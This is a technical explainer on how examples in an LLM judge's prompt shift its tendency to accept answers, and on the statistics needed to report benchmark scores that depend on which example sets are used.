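In many benchmarks, the model under test answers in free text. A second model, the LLM judge, accepts or rejects each answer, usually after comparing it with a reference answer. The judge is therefore a yes-or-no classifier, and the examples in its prompt can change its response bias. The refusal classifier from the earlier sections is a judge in this sense, because it sorts replies that other models wrote.

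Response bias does more damage here than on an ordinary yes-or-no test, where right and wrong extra yes answers partly cancel. A judged benchmark reports the share of answers that the judge accepts, so every extra yes raises the score. If a share θ of the answers is really correct,

reported score = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR.

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, as before. The model's reported score is 56%. If new examples in the judge's prompt cause the shift toward yes described in the first section, raising those rates to 92.5% and 40.5%, the same answers score 72%. A better model, with 70% correct, would score 62% with the first prompt and 77% with the second. The better model scores higher as long as both are graded with the same prompt. But if one paper uses the second prompt to grade the weaker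 model and another uses the first to grade the better model, the weaker model scores 10 points higher.

### The same answers under four sets of examples

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how examples in the prompt affect a model that judges answers to questions about short videos. An open video model wrote the answers, and Llama-3.1-8B judged them from the text alone. Its verdict was Yes or No, whichever had the higher probability. The study used 200 answers from NExT-QA, where the reference answers are often phrases, and 200 from MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. Two people labelled every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest.

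Each judge prompt contained four examples. The judge graded the same answers every time, so only the examples could change a verdict. The last two columns below are calculated from the error counts.

| Accepted:rejected examples | Judge accepted | Humans accepted | False accepts | False rejects | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, 1:3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| NExT-QA, 2:2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
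| NExT-QA, 2:2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| NExT-QA, 3:1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| MSVD-QA, 1:3 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| MSVD-QA, 2:2 (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| MSVD-QA, 2:2 (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| MSVD-QA, 3:1 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than the human annotators' on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Its d′ stayed within the range of the other sets, so the examples shifted its criterion and left its discrimination about the same. On the full NExT-QA test, the video model scored 82.2% with the 3:1 set and an average of 55.4% with the other three. A reader who didn't know about the judge's examples could mistake that difference for a 27-point improvement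 in the video model.

The balanced judge is less trustworthy than its totals suggest. With the first balanced set on NExT-QA, it misjudged 82 of the 200 answers, and its total was close to right only because 40 false accepts nearly offset 42 false rejects. It agreed with the human verdict on 59% of the answers, while a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 56.5%. At these error rates, the judge would give a score of 61% to a model with 90% of its answers correct and 49% to a model with 20% correct.

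### Why the shift went only one way

Prompts with mostly rejected examples produced no matching drop in acceptances. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased toward acceptance, so accepted examples add to the bias, while rejected ones must first cancel it.

The study's figures give this explanation little support. With balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate, and c was only slightly below zero. A lean alone also wouldn't explain the asymmetry. If the 1:3 set had moved c as far toward rejection as the 3:1 set moved it toward acceptance, the judge would have accepted only about 20% of the NExT-QA answers. Equal shifts would have such unequal effects only if many rejected answers lay just below the threshold and few accepted answers lay just above it. That is possible, but the study did not record the judge's probabilities,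 which would have settled the question. The 1:3 set may instead have had little effect on the log-odds.

The 3:1 result also rests on one set of examples in one order. That set had two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, while the others had one about timing and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues support their reading with runs that used a single example. Sets whose one example was accepted scored 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA than sets whose example was rejected. But there were only two sets of each kind, and one low-scoring set with a rejected example accounts for most of the difference. In those runs the examples also went to the video model, so they could have changed its answers.

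The study is good evidence that four examples can greatly inflate a small judge's scores. But it tested only one skewed set of examples in each direction, on one judge, which isn't enough to show that examples can raise scores but not lower them.

### Judges that accept too readily

Some other judges do tend to accept answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated how often a judge marks an answer correct when it isn't following the grading criteria. The estimate was 87% for Mistral-7B and 99% for Llama-2-70B, but only 19% for JudgeLM-7B.

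Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found the same tendency to say yes in larger models. They had 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, these errors lowered overall accuracy only slightly.

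Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out by rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it also accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. These rates give it a d′ of about 1.1, the same as a judge that accepts exactly 96% of valid feedback and rejects exactly 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini was therefore stricter than such a judge but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* cites Jain and colleagues' study as evidence of a one-directional bias. However, the judge prompt in that study contained a worked example, and the only verdict they print from that example is "valid". They did not test the prompt without the example, so it may have caused some of the bias they measured.

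### One draw of an example, or five

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how much the score depends on which example the evaluator draws. Without examples, the judge accepted 55.1% of the answers on the full NExT-QA test. With the first single example they drew, it accepted 71.2%, an apparent gain of 16.09 points. Four more draws gave 58.7%, 58.4%, 53.1% and 63.6%, of which 53.1% is below the score without examples.

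Over all five draws, the gain averaged 5.88 points (t = 1.93, p = 0.126). The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14, so five draws are too few to tell whether a single example helped. A paper that reported only the first draw would have reported a gain nearly three times the average.

On MSVD-QA, the same examples lowered the score by 3.4 points on average. Ahmad and colleagues think the examples' multi-word answers led the video model to write longer answers, which suits NExT-QA's references but not MSVD-QA's single-word ones. The spread between draws therefore reflects changes in both the answers and the judge. Scores varied much less with sets of four examples. Excluding the 3:1 set, they stayed within 4.2 points of one another on NExT-QA and 2.1 points on MSVD-QA.

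### Stronger judges and safety graders

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) tested balanced examples in *UDHRBench* with a safety-related judge, which decided whether a model's reply was aligned or misaligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They added two aligned and two misaligned examples to the judge's prompt, in alternating order, and changed nothing else. Each kind included one clear case and one borderline case. The table treats "misaligned" as the yes answer, and its rates are calculated from the paper's counts.

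| Judge | Misaligned replies flagged, without → with examples | Aligned replies flagged, without → with examples | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% → 88.3% | 11.2% → 9.5% | 2.5 → 2.5 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% → 76.5% | 6.8% → 6.0% | 2.3 → 2.3 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% → 81.2% | 8.6% → 6.4% | 2.3 → 2.4 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Fanar 27B | 25.7% → 45.2% | 0.9% → 2.7% | 1.7 → 1.8 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

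The examples changed how strict the judges were but barely changed how well they told the two kinds of reply apart. The first three judges became slightly more lenient, while Fanar, a model from Qatar, became much stricter. Fanar's figures are less certain because its safety filter blocked about a third of the requests. An even ratio therefore removes one source of bias, but the evaluator still has to measure the resulting threshold.

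Stronger judges show a similar pattern. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, check 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. They compared a brief prompt without examples, a fuller prompt with four examples and a long prompt with 14. Accuracy hardly changed, at 96.6%, 96.8% and 96.0%. But among the 12,000 verdicts for each prompt, false accepts fell from about 330 to 283 and then 249, while false rejects rose from 76 to 103 and then 226. GPT-5.6 Terra made 22 false accepts with both the brief and the long prompt, but its false rejects rose from 9 to 56.

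The examples may not be the cause, because the instructions changed along with them. The long prompt also told the judge to reject an answer if its reasoning contained a critical error, even when the final result looked right. That rule alone could make a judge stricter. The labels could also hide mistakes that nearly all the judge set-ups shared, because when at least 90% of them agreed on an answer, their majority verdict became the correct label. People decided only the 47 most disputed answers, and the judges were right on 64% of those.

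Rewording a safety grader's prompt can substantially change its threshold for harm, even without any examples. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade replies to 400 harmful requests, with 12 wordings of the grading prompt. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that range remained when the prompts had the same structure and differed only in phrasing. Zhang had no human labels to determine which wording was most accurate.

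A judge that picks the best of several answers is less affected by its examples, because a bias that raises every answer's score equally doesn't change the winner. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and counted a judgment as correct when the best answer alone got the top score. Accuracy was 71.7% without a scored example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. When they averaged eight scores per answer, using a bad answer as the example raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 81.7%.

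None of these studies varied the ratio of accepted to rejected examples in a frontier judge's prompt. It is unknown whether such a judge would show a jump similar to the 30-point one in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Choosing a judge's examples and checking its errors

Evaluators who pick examples of good work will mostly pick accepted answers, which is the arrangement that inflated scores in the NExT-QA test. Matched pairs make an even ratio easy to keep:

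```
Question: Why does the boy run to the door?
Reference: to let the dog in
Answer: The dog is waiting outside.
Is the answer correct? Yes

Question: Why does the boy run to the door?
Reference: to let the dog in
Answer: He is running through the hall.
Is the answer correct? No
```

The second answer may well be true of the video, but it doesn't give the reason. The evaluator should repeat the grading with several draws of such pairs. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four, along with a zero-shot run. Grading the same stored answers each time keeps changes in the judge separate from changes in the model under test.

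They also propose the calibration methods from the previous section as a remedy, but don't test them. Two of those methods are poorly suited to a judge. Batch calibration pushes the judge's acceptance rate toward one half, but that rate is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Contextual calibration treats "N/A" as an input with no correct answer, but a judge should normally reject it. The refusal task had the same problem. Setting the threshold on human-labeled answers, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, avoids both problems.

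Human labels are also the only way to measure how often the judge makes each kind of error. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes such a check for a safety grader built on DeepSeek-V3.2. One author labeled 624 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe replies (2.3%) and missed 3 of the 366 harmful ones (0.8%). The same replies were used to compare three versions of the grading instructions, so the true error rates may be slightly higher.

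Once the evaluator knows both rates, the equation for the reported score can run backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction

θ = (reported score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the lenient judge at the start of this section, that gives (0.717 − 0.405) / (0.925 − 0.405), or 60%, which is the model's true accuracy. The share of correct answers can differ between the human-labelled set and the test set, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

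The correction needs an accurate judge to work well. With human labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and an unlimited number of answers graded by the judge, the corrected score for that lenient judge has a standard error of about 5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B with the first balanced set on NExT-QA, it would be about 21 points, because the correction divides by the difference between the two rates, and that difference is small enough to magnify errors. Having people grade 200 of the test answers would give a standard error of 3.5 points in either case. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right about 85% of the time before the correction beats using the same number of human labels directly. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was good enough.

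Checking a judge against human labels is more worthwhile when the judge grades many models, because the evaluator can reuse the judge's error rates. Jain and colleagues reused error rates by fitting one equation to all their judges and models at once. With human labels for five models, their estimate of a sixth model's share of valid feedback was off by at most 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. A simpler rule, which rejected feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges did, was off by at most 2.8 points, but they needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

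Both corrections assume that the judge treats every model's answers alike. That assumption can be wrong. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false accepts, possibly because another Gemini model had written the answers. A check should therefore include answers from each family of models under test, with enough incorrect answers to measure the false-positive rate well. A random sample of 200 pieces of feedback from Jain and colleagues' data would contain only about 15 invalid ones, which is too few. Because new examples can change both error rates, the evaluator must repeat the check whenever the judge's prompt changes.

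## Comparing models over several example sets

Evaluators who compare two models usually give both the same examples, but the same example set can raise one model's score and lower the other's. Suppose two models each have a d′ of 1.68 on a balanced test. With a neutral prompt, the first leans slightly toward yes (c = −0.3) and the second leans toward no by the same amount (c = +0.3).

| Shared example set | First model | Second model |
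|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79% | 79% |
| Shifts both models toward yes by 0.3 | 76% | 80% |
| Shifts both models toward no by 0.3 | 80% | 76% |

Each set moves both models' criteria by the same amount and leaves their skill unchanged, yet the choice of set determines which model has the higher accuracy. Comparing d′ instead of accuracy would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't help if a set taught the rule to one model better than to the other.

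Prompts can also affect models differently. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges grade 141 replies from a safety benchmark under several wordings of the grading prompt. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average verdict, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, because rewording the prompt affected some judges differently from others.

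### Five draws on current models

The best measurements on recent models come from a two-answer image task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. Every prompt began with four labelled portraits, two real and two AI-generated. They first used the same hand-picked set for all the models, then repeated the test with five random sets. They scored each model by balanced accuracy.

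| Model | Shared hand-picked set | Mean of five random sets | Standard deviation over the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.8% | 92.1% | 4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 91.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | 84.4% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 87.1% | 83.6% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 84.1% | 3.5 |

Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 1.5 points with the shared, hand-picked set and by 7.5 points on average over the random sets. Fable had its lowest score of all six runs with the hand-picked set, while GPT-5.5, Qwen and Sonnet scored about 3 points above their averages. A model's score on a single set could be much further from its average. GPT-5.5 ranged from 72.3% to 89.0%, and GPT-5.6-Sol fell to 84.5% on one draw.

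Only some of this variation comes from the examples. Each draw also changed a few of the test portraits, and the models' answers can change even when the prompt doesn't. Kim and colleagues reran the same prompt on four models. Sonnet changed 1.5% of its answers, compared with 6.8% when the examples changed. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% with the same prompt and 11.4% with new examples, so Kim and colleagues attribute most of its instability to noise between runs. But if 9.1% of the answers changed at random, the score would vary by only about 2 points. A standard deviation of 6.1 suggests that on some draws many answers changed in the same direction, which would happen if the examples had shifted the criterion.

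Text tasks show somewhat smaller spreads. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation between example sets ranged from 1.5 points for Gemma-2-9B to 3.9 for Llama-3-8B. Alturayeif and colleagues ran five random sets five times each on their yes-or-no task of linking software documents, and performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some sets beat zero-shot prompting and others did worse. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) reports differences between sets of three examples for two small open models that extracted data from forms, even when the sets were drawn by the same method. The five single-example draws in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* had a wider range, 18 points.

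### What happens to rankings

Research on model rankings has mostly varied the instructions rather than the examples. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models using many paraphrases of the instructions for 39 tasks. Changing the paraphrase greatly altered the models' scores and their relative performance. They argued that benchmarks should stop relying on a single instruction per task.

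Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, repeated this kind of test on 12 newer open models. Each answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions without examples under 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. Four of the models came first under at least one set-up. Two of these came first in 24 of the 26 set-ups between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two came first once each, by one question and by three.

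Parupudi also finds that neighbouring models on the leaderboard tie, or nearly tie, on the questions that both answer consistently under all 26 set-ups, and concludes that unstable questions produce the ranking. The ties are partly a result of how the test selects questions. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong are mostly very easy or very hard for it, and such questions rarely separate two models of similar skill. Few questions qualify, too. For the four pairs that differed on exactly one qualifying question, only 75 to 158 of the 3,679 questions qualified. The ties therefore don't show that neighbouring models are equally good.

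Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, studied the ranking of prompts for a single model. They wrote 20 zero-shot prompts for each of two benchmarks and tested them on three small open models, using five random subsets of the questions. With 200 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B's prompt rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 between subsets, but the same prompt came first in both subsets in only one of the ten pairs. A ranking can therefore be stable overall even when first place among several good prompts is largely determined by chance.

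Du and colleagues try to make the choice more reliable by subtracting a penalty for variability from each prompt's average score before picking the highest-scoring prompt. The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. In their 18 comparisons on held-out subsets, this method did better than choosing by the plain average six times, worse four times and equally well eight times.

The same reasoning applies to models, although this study didn't rank them. If two models' averages differ by less than the spread between example sets, their order will often change from one set to another, even if the rest of the leaderboard stays nearly the same.

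### A fixed set or many sets

One response is to fix a single set of examples and publish it. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating base models, provides five hand-picked examples for each of ten benchmarks, along with the prompts and code. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues chose clear examples and balanced the answers, avoiding sets such as four A's and one B. On BoolQ, one of the ten, the most even split five examples allow is 3:2.

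They wanted a standard because published scores were often impossible to compare. On ARC-Challenge, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave Llama-2-13B 59.4% and Llama-3-8B 60.2%, while Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both used 25 examples, but the leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full answers and Meta showed the model lettered options. This difference widened the gap between the two models from 0.8 points to 11. Fixing the examples therefore makes scores comparable only if the evaluator also fixes the rest of the procedure.

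Gu and colleagues reviewed the main evaluation tools in 2024 and found that their use of few-shot examples varied. MMLU was customarily run with five fixed examples that came with the benchmark. The Hugging Face leaderboard sampled 25 examples for ARC-Challenge, ten for HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a text continues), and five for WinoGrande (a test of working out what a word refers to). HELM, a large benchmark suite from Stanford, used no examples for HellaSwag.

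A fixed set of examples lets anyone reproduce a score and compare a new model with old results without rerunning the older models. But the score only describes performance with that set. If the set happens to favor one model, every later comparison with that model has the same bias, and testing more items will not reveal it. Developers can also tune their models to a published set.

The alternative is to resample, drawing several example sets at random and averaging the scores. This estimates performance over the sets the evaluator could reasonably have chosen, so the evaluator has to define that group first. For the refusal task, it could be every set of two yes and two no examples from the labelled pool, in random order. Allowing 1:3 and 3:1 ratios of yes to no examples would increase the spread of scores, because the ratio affects the criterion.

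An evaluator can test models on several example sets and still fix those sets in advance. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* drew ten sets in advance for each task and setting, balanced the answers where possible, and used the same sets for every test item and every model. An evaluator who publishes ten such sets gets a reproducible score and a measure of how much the score depends on the examples.

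Drawing or fixing the example sets before testing any model also prevents researchers from picking sets that favor a particular model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models and found that every model, including the one that normally came last, could rank first if it received its best prompt while the others received default or poor ones.

### The standard error with one set and with ten

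The uncertainty of an average score has three sources. If an evaluator runs m example sets on the same n items, then

variance of the mean score = (variance between sets) / m + (variance between items) / n + (interaction) / (mn).

The first term covers the effect of each example set on the overall score. The second covers chance variation in which items are in the test. The interaction term covers items that a model gets right with some sets and wrong with others, beyond any overall shift in score. Messing adds terms for judges, temperatures (settings that control randomness in the model's output) and repeated runs.

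Take a test of 1,000 items on which a model averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between sets, and leave out the interaction. Each answer is right or wrong, so the variance between items is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With one set, the variance of the score is

0.03² / 1 + 0.16 / 1,000 = 0.00106,

and its square root, the standard error, is about 3.3 points. With ten sets, the first term falls to a tenth and the standard error is about 1.6 points.

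| Example sets | Standard error, 1,000 items | Standard error, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.26 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 0.40 |

With 1,000 items, adding more example sets can't reduce the standard error below 1.26 points, because every set is tested on the same items. Adding items helps little when there is only one set. Going from 1,000 items to 10,000 lowers the standard error only from 3.26 to 3.03, while using five sets on the original items lowers it to 1.84 with half as many model calls. Gu and colleagues similarly limit large benchmarks to 1,000 items, arguing that choices such as prompt format usually matter more than the extra items.

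The usual formula for a confidence interval includes the variance between items but not between example sets, so the interval becomes more misleading as the test grows. In this example, a nominal 95% interval from one set would contain the model's average over all sets 88% of the time with 100 items, 55% with 1,000 and 20% with 10,000. Messing found the same pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena.

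Leaving out the interaction has little effect on these figures. If 0.04 of the 0.16 is interaction, the standard error with one set stays at 3.3, and with ten sets it falls to 1.5 instead of 1.6. The lowest possible value becomes 1.1. Uncertainty in the estimated spread between sets matters more. If ten sets show a standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could be from about 2.1 to 5.5. With five sets, the range is about 1.8 to 8.6.

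The spread may also be much smaller than 3 points. On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, and that the wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty. In such a case, it is better to add more items. Messing recommends running a small pilot to find where the variance comes from before using the rest of the budget.

### Getting more from the same number of calls

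Running ten sets on 1,000 items takes 10,000 model calls. An evaluator who needs only the average can use 1,000 calls instead, in either of two ways. Testing each of the ten sets on a different 100 items gives almost the same standard error, 1.6 points. Drawing a new set for every item lowers the standard error to about 1.3 points, because the effects of 1,000 sets largely cancel.

Testing each example set on different items gives a poor estimate of the spread between sets. With 100 items per set, chance differences in the items alone give the scores a standard deviation of 4 points. A true spread of 3 points between sets would then appear as a spread of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². The variance due to items can in principle be subtracted, but with ten sets the result is too imprecise to be useful. When every set is tested on the same items, their difficulty affects all the scores equally and doesn't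 inflate the spread.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed PromptEval, which runs each prompt on only a few items and uses a statistical model to estimate the missing results. PromptEval recovered the distribution of scores over hundreds of prompts using about as many evaluations as testing two to four prompts in full.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) presents a simpler successor to PromptEval. The researchers assume that each prompt has its own probability of a right answer and that these probabilities follow a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, which they fit to the number of right answers per prompt. With 300 answers from MMLU, the estimated distribution of scores was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for the basic version of PromptEval. A version of PromptEval that also uses information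 about the prompts' content did better on some benchmarks and with more answers.

Either method could be used with example sets instead of prompts, but 300 answers would be too few if the spread were 3 points. Assuming that every set gives the average score would be off by only 2.4 points.

### A paired comparison

To compare two models, the evaluator should run both on the same sets and the same items, and then analyse the differences. The scores might look like this for 1,000 items and ten sets:

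| Set | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 79.0% | +3.1 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 76.9% | +1.5 |
| 3 | 84.0% | 80.3% | +3.7 |
| 4 | 76.2% | 77.5% | −1.3 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 78.8% | +2.1 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 79.1% | +4.2 |
| 7 | 77.0% | 78.2% | −1.2 |
| 8 | 81.5% | 77.4% | +4.1 |
| 9 | 79.6% | 76.0% | +3.6 |
| 10 | 77.0% | 76.8% | +0.2 |
| Mean | 80.0% | 78.0% | +2.0 |

Model A wins on average, but an evaluator who had used only set 4 or set 7 would have reported the opposite. The calculation for the average difference has three steps:

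1. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Dividing by √10 gives 0.67 points, the uncertainty from the choice of sets.
2. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the share of sets on which B was right from the share on which A was right. If these 1,000 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, dividing by √1,000 gives 0.95 points, the uncertainty from the choice of items.
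3. The combined standard error is √(0.67² + 0.95²), or about 1.2 points. This counts the interaction twice, which makes the result slightly too large.

The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +4.3 points, so the test doesn't quite establish that A is better. Treating the two models' scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.1 points. Pairing the scores reduces the error because items that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and some example sets raise or lower both scores. Quadrupling the number of items would cut the standard error to about 0.8 points, but quadrupling the number of sets would cut it only to 1.0.

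A test based on a single set can give false confidence. Suppose the two models disagree on 150 items with set 6, and A is right on 96 of them. McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements favour one model more than chance would explain, gives a p-value below 0.001. That is strong evidence that A is better with set 6, but the test doesn't account for how the result might change with another set.

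McNemar's test also depends on the base rate. Kim and colleagues used it to compare Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 on the shared set and found a significant difference (p = 0.023), although the models' balanced accuracies were only 1.5 points apart. The test weights every portrait equally, and two thirds of the portraits were AI-generated. According to the paper's accuracy figures, Fable classified 183 of the 198 portraits correctly and GPT-5.5 classified 167, a gap of 8 points. Fable called 23% of the real photographs AI-generated, but this had little effect on its overall accuracy because only a third of the portraits were real. Fable did distinguish real from AI-generated portraits better, with a d′ of 3.4 against 2.4. To compare balanced accuracies, the evaluator can calculate the paired differences separately for yes items and no items and then average the two results.

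### Mixed models

Statisticians can estimate all these sources of variation at once with a mixed model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-3, apply one to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST is the US standards agency. In its simplest form, such a model is

log-odds of a right answer = model's ability − question's difficulty.

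The statistical model is called mixed because it treats each language model's ability as a fixed number to estimate and the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The fit also estimates the width of that curve, and a wide curve means that results differ a lot from question to question. If a language model answers the same question correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, that variation is counted separately, as within-question variation.

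NIST's summary of the work, *New Report* (2026), describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One asks questions about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each validity question, but their results varied more from one table question to another. So repeating each question should help more on the validity task, and adding questions should help more on the table task.

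Keller and colleagues also distinguish accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions that it might have contained. The second has a wider confidence interval, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know only how models perform with one published example set can leave out the variance between sets, but has to include it when making a claim about how they perform with examples in general.

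To do that, the evaluator adds a random term for the example set, and another for how much each set's effect differs between models. The second term matters most in a comparison, since a shift common to both models cancels. For a yes-or-no test, it is more informative to model the answer yes than the right answer:

z(P(yes)) = −(c + set's shift in c) + (d′ + set's change in d′) × x,

where x is +½ for a true yes item and −½ for a true no item. Without the two set terms, this is the same as the formulas for the true-positive and false-positive rates in the first section. The fit then shows whether example sets mainly change a model's readiness to say yes or its ability to tell the items apart. An item term can be added as before, though it changes the scale on which the fit measures d′.

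This requires a crossed design, in which every example set is tested on the same items. *Brittlebench* (2026) also divides variance among items, prompt changes and runs, but its statistical model treats the changes to each item's prompt as specific to that item. That design measures how unstable the answers are overall, but it can't distinguish a prompt that shifts the answers to every item toward yes from separate changes that affect different items.

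### When the worst set matters more than the mean

The average score over the example sets suits a general comparison of models. The score with one particular prompt is more relevant to a company that will use only that prompt. The worst score over the sets matters most when other people will choose the examples and nobody will retest the model.

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, describe such a situation in medicine, where the same model may run with a vendor's default prompt, a hospital's template or a local team's edits. Their tests included two-answer questions about patient records, such as whether a chart supports a given instruction. More accurate models did not always give more stable answers when the wording changed. The researchers measured stability by the flip rate, the share of answers that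 change between prompts, and propose choosing prompts for both a low flip rate and high accuracy. A low flip rate is not enough, because a model that answers yes to everything never changes an answer.

A stable score doesn't guarantee stable answers either. In the portrait test, Gemma-4-31B's balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points over the five random sets, but 29% of its answers changed at least once across all six runs. The changes largely cancelled out in the overall score. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but not when a patient's result depends on which prompt the hospital uses.

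The lowest observed score is a poor measure of the worst case because it tends to fall as the evaluator tries more example sets. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of ten scores would average about 75.4%, and the lowest of 100 about 72.5%. The 5th percentile, the score that 5% of sets fall below, is 75.1% however many sets the evaluator tries. The evaluator can estimate it from ten sets with a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting chance error from the choice of test questions.

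For a yes-or-no classifier, the evaluator should look for the worst-case rate of the most harmful error. Suppose the refusal classifier has a d′ of 1.68 and a c that averages 0 across example sets, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With the 5% of sets that make it most reluctant to answer yes, its balanced accuracy falls from 80% to 77% or lower, which looks tolerable, but the share of refusals it misses rises from 20% to at least 36%.

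## What a benchmark report should state

Readers can't judge how much a score depends on the examples in the prompt unless the evaluator describes those examples. Most published scores come with much less detail than readers need to do this.

### How evaluators report scores now

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, evaluation tools and direct contributions. They checked whether each result came with the settings needed to repeat it. They required only the temperature and the output length limit for ordinary benchmarks, and two more settings for tests of AI agents. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The length limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%.

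A missing length limit matters on a yes-or-no test because a reasoning model can reach the limit before it answers. But the check doesn't require the prompt text, the number of examples or the examples, so the 96.5% doesn't measure how often evaluators leave those out. The version for general readers words the warning as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A result can get that warning for a missing temperature even if the evaluator published the whole prompt, while a result that lists the temperature and length limit gets no warning even if the prompt is missing.

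The percentages also describe records in a database, so the real gap in reporting may be smaller. An evaluator may have given the temperature in a paper, for example, while the leaderboard entry left it out. The gap seems to be widest for companies that test their own models. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained neither of the two basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

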